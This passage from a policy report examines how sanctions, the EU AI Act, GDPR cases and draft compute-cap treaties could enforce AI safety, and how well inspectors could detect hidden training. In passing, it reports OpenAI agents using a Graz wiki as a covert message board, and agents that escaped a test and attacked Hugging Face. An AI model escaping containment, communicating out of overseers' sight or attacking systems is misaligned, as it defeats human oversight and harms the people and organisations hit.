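A Chinese developer under blocking sanctions would lose access to all services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including their clouds and app stores. Nvidia could not sell it chips without Treasury approval, even with a Commerce Department licence. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully keep renting to it in ringgit, but an operator with dollar loans and American suppliers would probably end the contract.

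A sanctioned company's foreign customers would have trouble paying it. A retailer in São Paulo that sent dollars would find the money frozen in New York. It could pay in yuan if its bank were willing to handle the transfer. A Hong Kong listing might formally remain in place, but American shareholders would be unable to trade normally and international brokers would stay away. Hong Kong banks can be very cautious. Carrie Lam, then the city's chief executive, said in November 2020 that she kept piles of cash at home because American sanctions had left her without a bank account.

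Inside China the effect would be much smaller. Customers would keep paying in yuan through Chinese banks, and state funds could replace foreign investors, as they did for SenseTime. Anyone who had downloaded the developer's weights would still have them. American websites that host models might remove the developer's page, though they could argue that the emergency-powers statute's exemption for "informational materials" allows them to leave the files up.

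The damage would therefore vary widely between companies. MiniMax told investors before its Hong Kong listing that it earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China, whereas Zhipu earned most of its revenue at home. The same order could threaten MiniMax's survival but be only costly and inconvenient for Zhipu.

### Chokepoints and their limits

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of this power. Banks gain by joining the network that most other banks already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies competent to use it, can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their argument explains why Europe, with an economy similar in size to America's, could not protect Total. Euros are widely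 used, but Total's lenders and shareholders were in America.

*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) measures the concentration using records of which banks hold accounts with which others. By a standard measure of centrality, the top ten banks account for 77% of the dollar network and 52% of the yuan network. Among sanctioned banks with at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% to 28%. Sanctioned banks also lost yuan correspondents, which fits the behaviour of Chinese banks in 2024. Correspondents withdrew from unsanctioned banks in the same countries too, probably because they feared further sanctions.

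Losing access to American banks does not necessarily make a target change its policy. In the most cited count, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 204 episodes. Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, rejecting the others mainly because force or the threat of it had produced the outcome. Daniel Drezner argued instead that such lists undercount successes, because they miss cases where a government concedes before threatened sanctions are imposed. All these figures concern governments, which will accept heavy losses over territory or survival. A company deciding whether to pay for a safety test has less at stake and should be easier to influence, unless its government tells it to refuse.

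#### Does overuse push people away from the dollar?

The Treasury's main sanctions list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, and now has nearly 20,000. Jack Lew, Obama's Treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overuse of sanctions could drive business to other currencies and financial systems. China opened its own system for cross-border yuan payments, CIPS, in 2015. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), 43% more than the year before and as much as the dollar system CHIPS settles in about 13 working days.

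Matvos and Neiman found that the move to the yuan has occurred mainly in heavily sanctioned countries. In 2021 the yuan almost never offered Belarusian banks the shortest payment route to a bank abroad. By 2025 it did so for about a fifth of foreign banks, more than the dollar alone did. Outside the four most heavily sanctioned countries in their study, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. On this evidence, a few sanctions on AI companies would not endanger the dollar. A wide sanctions campaign against China's large banks might, because those banks could make CIPS a full substitute, but no government has tried it.

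### Could the Treasury sanction a developer for skipping a safety test?

It probably could not do so for the missed test alone under current orders. The president normally begins by declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, as President Clinton did over Iran in 1995. An executive order then defines whom the Treasury may list, and each listing cites a clause of that order. In April, for example, OFAC (2026) blocked a man living in Cambodia under a subsection of the 2015 order on malicious cyber activity.

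That order might cover a developer whose model attacked American hospitals, but failing to test a model is not a cyberattack. A 2005 order on weapons of mass destruction is a slightly closer fit, because it covers foreign activities that "pose a risk of materially contributing" to proliferation. The Treasury might argue that releasing a model that can help a novice obtain a pathogen meets this description. Officials would then need evidence of what the model can do. If the weights were open, they could run the test the developer skipped, but if the model were closed, they could judge it only by its answers.

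The president could fill the gap with a new order, without Congress. An article in Just Security proposes one against Chinese laboratories that distil American models, along with investment bans and Entity List additions. In July the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, without opposition, a bill to sanction model theft. Critics object that the bill relies on breach of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and change often, according to SUN MEDIA's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026). Rule content matters here because vague grounds for sanctions would let officials target almost any foreign customer of an American laboratory. An order on safety testing could be narrower, perhaps covering any foreign company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and released it without testing by a named body.

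Such an order would have two legal weaknesses. The threat it addresses must come at least in substantial part from abroad, so the president could use it against Moonshot but not against OpenAI for the same omission. The exemption for informational materials could also protect published weights and perhaps a chatbot's answers. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they halted the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

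The Treasury would also have to offer a way off the list, as it has done before in return for changes at a foreign company. In April 2018 it blocked Rusal, the Russian aluminium producer, because the oligarch Oleg Deripaska controlled it. Deripaska then gave up control and cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70% to under 45%, and both companies accepted new directors and continuing disclosure to the Treasury. The sanctions on them ended in January 2019. Rusal sold most of its metal outside Russia and could not have operated for long without foreign buyers and banks. MiniMax might accept testing on similar terms, but a developer that depends on Chinese customers and state money would have much less reason to.

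## The EU AI Act and access to the European market

The European Union can shut a company out of a market of about 450 million people, though it cannot cut one off from dollar payments. It relies on this power over market access to enforce the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act's rules on frontier models are the most detailed that any government can now enforce, so they are a good test of how far precise rules bind a developer that would lose little by ignoring them.

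### Which models the Act covers

Whether the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply depends on where a company offers a model, regardless of where it trained it. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This means making the model available there for the first time. A company in Hangzhou has to comply if it sells a customer in Lyon access to its model, but a laboratory in Lyon that served only Canadians would not have to follow the rules on models.

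The Act's coverage of indirect sales is less certain. Suppose a Brazilian firm builds the Hangzhou model into a travel app and sells the app in Portugal, where the model's developer has never offered anything. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, thinks the developer is probably covered, but no regulator or court has confirmed this.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of closed models must also prepare technical documentation. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Renting the chips for a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which is small by frontier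 standards. Even so, Zhipu's GLM-5 may fall just below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control;
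- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the documents and answers the Commission's questions. Because the fines fall on the developer, having a representative in the EU does not give officials any assets to seize if the developer doesn't pay.

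### The code of practice

Independent experts turned these duties into a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is much more specific than the Act. A signatory must send the Commission a report on each new model and normally has to bring in outside evaluators. It has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But the code sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, so each company sets its own criteria, although officials can challenge them.

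Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the Act. Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission. According to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, other companies should expect more requests for information and have to give more detailed answers. Meta evidently preferred this mild penalty to signing.

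### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access.

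Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly postpones separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later. It also gives the AI Office new powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, which would include most major chatbots. Officials can enter the developer's business premises, but only those "located in the Union", and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

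Whether a developer pays a fine depends on how much it earns in Europe. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $40 billion worldwide, including $8 billion from the EU. The maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which the company would pay to keep the $8 billion. If only $800 million came from the EU, the fine would exceed a year's European revenue, and the company might do better to leave. If a company is willing to leave, the Commission can take little more than its European business and whatever assets it keeps there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Dublin and many European customers, so they have a lot to lose.

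#### The first four months

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials prefer technical discussions with developers but may use formal powers where talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. They also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request receives a second, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring that one.

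An incident involving OpenAI soon tested the duty to report. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received an incident report but would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The drafting matters here because "undue delay" is open to argument and the misuse of a wiki may not fit any of the code's deadlines.

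On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. European officials had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The approaching August deadline may have contributed to Anthropic's decision, though the company was also repairing its relations with governments at the time. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules by early December.

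Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the AI Office is small. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. It also has to consider how the US government will respond. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law in July, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences for the EU. In December 2025, the State Department had barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped write Europe's digital laws, from entering the United States. Fear of retaliation could make the Commission reluctant to use even clear powers over companies with large European businesses, much as such fear has slowed additions to the American Entity List.

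### Two companies that denied European jurisdiction

The AI Act is too new to have produced a case of open defiance, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU privacy law, has. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour there.

#### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied the GDPR to two foreign chatbots. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it immediately blocked Italian users and negotiated with the Garante. It restored ChatGPT within a month, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

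In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but press reports at the time found that people could still use the website.

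The regulator and the law were the same in both cases, but OpenAI had more reason to comply because it was building a paid business in Europe, while DeepSeek was giving its chatbot away. The comparison supports the claim that reach matters more than rule content, although DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition and consumer authority opened its own investigation in June 2025 over DeepSeek's weak warnings that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to warn users more clearly. DeepSeek may have come to value its European users, or it may have agreed because clearer warnings took little effort to add.

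#### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied tens of billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Its customers, mostly American police forces, use them to identify people. European authorities found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing Europeans' faces.

| Country | Date of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
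| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing |

These fines add up to about €96 million, excluding the additional Dutch penalty, and no one has reported Clearview paying any of it. The company said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. In Britain it did contest a fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal accepted its argument on jurisdiction in 2023, but a higher tribunal rejected it in 2025.

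This case is one of the clearest examples of good rules without enforcement reach. The authorities knew of the breach, agreed on what the law required and were willing to punish the company. In the earlier formula, *p* and *q* were close to one, but *C*, the cost to the company, was almost zero.

Clearview has given up much more in the United States. In 2022, to settle a case under Illinois's biometric data law, it agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the country. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement, which entitles people in the database to a share of the company worth about $52 million. Illinois and the EU both restrict the use of people's faces without consent, but only the plaintiffs in Illinois had a court with power over the company's property.

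#### When a company has nothing in Europe

A regulator can still act against people and companies on its own territory:

- **Customers.** Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, and the police could not say they were outside Swedish jurisdiction.
- **Intermediaries.** In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The notice obliged the two companies to review the app, though not to remove it.
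- **Managers.** The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Such a case could make travel to Europe risky for the people it names, but it would not take money from a company in New York.

These measures can deny a foreign company business in Europe, but they give it little reason to change what it does elsewhere. Clearview, for example, did not stop collecting photographs.

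### Models the Act misses

A company can avoid the Act's rules for its most capable model by never offering that model in Europe. The Act exempts models used only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission while training is still under way. But suppose a developer trains a model in Texas with 10²⁷ FLOP, uses it only to design later models, and sells Europeans a smaller one. The developer must follow the rules for the smaller model, but it probably doesn't have to give the Commission an evaluation or incident report for the larger one. A model that is not on the European market can still harm Europeans. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, and similar agents could also attack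 a hospital in Lyon.

Open weights cause the opposite problem, because the law covers the developer but officials cannot control the copies. Publishing weights for download in Europe normally counts as placing the model on the market, and a model with systemic risk gets no exemption for being open-source. Moonshot would therefore have to give the Commission an evaluation of any such model it publishes there. If it refused, officials could ask Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to take down the model's page, but Europeans could still get the files from a Chinese website.

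A developer can also exclude the EU in its licence. Meta's terms for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that process images give no rights to people or companies based there. People in the EU can still find the weights on file-sharing sites, but a bank would be unwise to build on them without a licence. Caputo and colleagues note that officials struggle to attribute harm from open models to the original developer, and suggest offering developers of open models free evaluations. This might attract developers that want a safety certificate, but those that expect a bad result would have no reason to accept.

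### Do companies follow European rules everywhere?

None of this would matter much if companies chose to apply European rules worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this tendency the Brussels effect. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes its de facto form, in which companies use one standard everywhere to avoid the cost of two, from its de jure form, in which other governments copy the law.

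The cost argument is strong for rules that affect how frontier models are trained. Few developers would pay for a second training run just for Europe, so a developer that changes its training to comply with EU rules will normally sell the changed model everywhere. Testing is similar, since an evaluation done for the Commission also reveals dangers to users outside Europe. Product features are different because a company can switch off image generation or turn on an age check in one country fairly cheaply.

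Companies' behaviour broadly fits this distinction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each apply one safety framework to the models they sell around the world. During its dispute with the Garante, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, but it offered the objection form only in Europe and the age check only in Italy. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). By then, X had stopped all users from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked the generation of similar images only where they were illegal.

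It is harder to show that Europe caused the worldwide changes. The three developers had safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, and X was also under pressure from California and from governments in Asia. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, much as the European code does. The similarity could be a de jure effect, but the law's drafters could also have taken the idea from the companies' own practice.

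Developers have also held products back from Europe. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about eleven weeks later. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 because of a competition law, and Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models, citing uncertainty over European rules, chiefly on privacy. Most of these delays lasted months, and none of the three companies mainly blamed the Act's safety duties. So far there is no clear case of a developer keeping a frontier model out of Europe to avoid testing it.

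The Brussels effect also depends on reach, because a company has no reason to adopt a European standard worldwide unless it wants European customers. For companies that do, detailed rules can guide safety work in a way that a crude order cannot. In his June letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to stop, whereas the code specifies what Anthropic should test and when it should report. A Chinese developer that earns almost nothing in Europe can disregard the code, however detailed it is.

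## Draft treaties that cap computing power, and what inspectors could detect

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission relies on developers to report when a training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Rival governments would want better evidence from each other, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties meant to provide it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, offer one of the fullest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary.

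The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, a term the researchers use for AI far more capable than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. Governments that reject this view could still learn from the draft, because a milder cap would need many of the same checks.

### What the draft forbids

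The United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body that keeps records and coordinates inspections. The draft sets these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement. This limit is partly for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
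- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimate given earlier for Zhipu's GLM-5 is seven times the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a level below the frontier because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

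The draft also requires that any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, be kept in a declared site that inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and can continue running existing models. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into shared buildings and use them remotely.

Governments have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters. They must then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since the draft's appendix allows two years for registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

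### Countries outside the treaty, and members that break it

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to a country that stays out of the treaty. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent dangerous AI development there. In a reply to critics, MIRI also proposes banning imports of non-members' AI services and giving countries that join access to the coalition's computing power. It expects the chips outside the coalition to matter less each year as they wear out and become obsolete.

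All this assumes that Washington and Beijing have already agreed. On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes a complementary treaty in which middle powers use trade restrictions to press other countries, including the superpowers, to accept verification. The process could then start without the superpowers, although middle powers would be threatening countries they depend on for trade.

When one member suspects another of a breach, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council can then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

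The weakness of this procedure is that the Council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and needs both to agree, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever used the procedure, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

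The draft's real penalty against either superpower is therefore "Protective Actions", which one member can take alone on credible evidence. That member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. As a last resort, it may sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Few generals would count on a nuclear-armed rival to keep its promise. The treaty would give each superpower better information about the other and some legal cover, but little new power to punish it.

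A member may leave after a year's notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to race ahead would have a strong incentive not to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

### Caps a thousand times apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways of verifying them. Four, all from 2025, give numbers: the Scher draft, a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

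| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit on size |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s |

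The lowest cap would push developers back to models smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The highest is at the top of the range GCSP found in Chinese and American drafts for the most advanced systems, so it would probably hold developers near the frontier. The caps are all equally clear as rules but would require very different amounts of policing.

### What inspectors would do

Checking any of these caps takes four steps:

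1. **Declare existing chips.** Owners report what they have and where. Inspectors compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records and visit the sites.
2. **Track new chips.** Inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and production stops at any plant where they cannot do so. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes this step easier.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors look for forbidden training at the declared sites.
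4. **Find undeclared sites.** Governments search for chips that nobody reported.

The third step is harder than counting chips, because a row of servers looks much the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The Scher draft lists cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could still run finished models but large-scale training would be impractical with 2025 methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor a cluster's connection to the outside world for evidence of what the whole cluster is doing, but expressly excludes the search for undeclared chips.

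A low cap makes even declared sites hard to check. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A tenth of that is enough for a run that exceeds the Scher cap, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's work. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99%. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the smaller site's monthly output would be only 1% of what a banned run requires, so rough measurements would be enough.

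### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, think the fourth step will fail first as caps get lower. They use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

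Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm.

Satellites can find the biggest data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense because smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

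There are also many more small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that about 100 H100s need. The Scher draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need a tip from an informant or an intelligence agency to know which sites to inspect.

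These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a capable government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that they consider only specialised AI chips and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic policing, and the response to a breach. In terms of the earlier formula, their analysis is about *p*, the chance of detection. It does not cover whether anyone would act on a satellite photograph, or what the offender would lose.

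### Why a stricter cap is harder to police

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% use. Ten thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. Dividing 10²⁴ by that gives 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The same sum for other sites and caps gives these rounded times:

| Size of site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
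| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization, which cuts the time needed to reach the cap by more than half. Under these assumptions, 10,000 chips reach it in 1.2 days and 16 chips reach it in two years.

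To break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer needs a site with nearly 100,000 H100s that draws about 100 MW for months. Satellites would very probably find it, and governments would have time to debate their response. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in a month, at a site much too small for satellites to spot reliably. A site with 10,000 chips is easier to see, but it could finish the run before the end of the five days the accused government has to explain itself.

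*A Narrow Path* limits the size of clusters as well as the computing power used in training, which makes enforcement easier. The largest cluster it allows would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the size limit would restrain developers more than the training cap. Inspectors can check cluster size by counting chips, without knowing what the chips have been running.

The choice of cap therefore affects how much a penalty can achieve. Suppose again that a developer gains $2 billion by cheating, that governments act on half of the breaches they discover, and that the penalty costs the developer $10 billion. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a run above 10²⁷ FLOP, the expected cost is $4.5 billion and the developer complies. If they have a 10% chance of detecting one just above 10²⁴, the expected cost is $0.5 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $40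 billion to deter it. The detection chances are invented, but a given penalty deters less when detection is less likely. A government that lowers the cap without improving detection may get less compliance, even with the same power to punish.

Treaty drafters have previously adjusted rules to what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. But a cap on computing power that is easy to enforce is of little use if it is too high. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can help someone start a pandemic, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP will not prevent that, even with perfect compliance.

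The problem also gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²³ within two years to keep the same abilities out of reach, and 1,000 H100s could perform that much computation in three days.

This is why the draft also bans some research into better algorithms and chips, but that ban would be even harder to police. Scher reports that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the size at which the draft starts monitoring clusters, and Scher calls clusters that small effectively undetectable. Some important ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

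Verifying the rest depends mainly on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. One model for the rewards is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses informally that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If so, the ban would delay progress even if some work continued in secret.

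### The case for layered verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful, because inspectors need not rely on any one method. They describe six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblowers;
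- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

If each of the six layers had only a 30% chance of exposing a breach and all were fully independent, together they would have an 88% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice the layers would overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. For example, a government that can frighten engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator will choose the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at declared sites but only 20% at undeclared ones, a determined violator's chance of being caught would be close to 20%.

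The three layers that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones still need years of development and testing by hostile experts. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the Scher cap. Their optimism about verification therefore applies better to caps of 10²⁵ FLOP or more than to the draft's much lower cap.

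In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments need no new technology to verify a slowdown. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. To check for secret projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

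This would probably work well at known companies, where a large secret training run would leave traces in many people's work. It would be less effective against a secret government project staffed by people the inspectors have never met. Sales records help detect such a project, but about a million chips may already be unaccounted for.

The plan would also be politically difficult. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal the companies' secrets anyway, and that Americans and Russians let each other's inspectors count warheads. But reading a laboratory's code reveals its methods, while an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one. An administration that accuses Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable would struggle to invite Chinese officials to read Anthropic's code.

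### Checking an evaluation agreement

An evaluation agreement lets developers train large models if they submit to tests, which avoids the dispute over how low to set a cap. But testers need to see more than the number and location of a company's chips. Baker and colleagues' full scheme has developers declare their most valuable secrets (model weights, code, training data and records of use) in a form that keeps them confidential.

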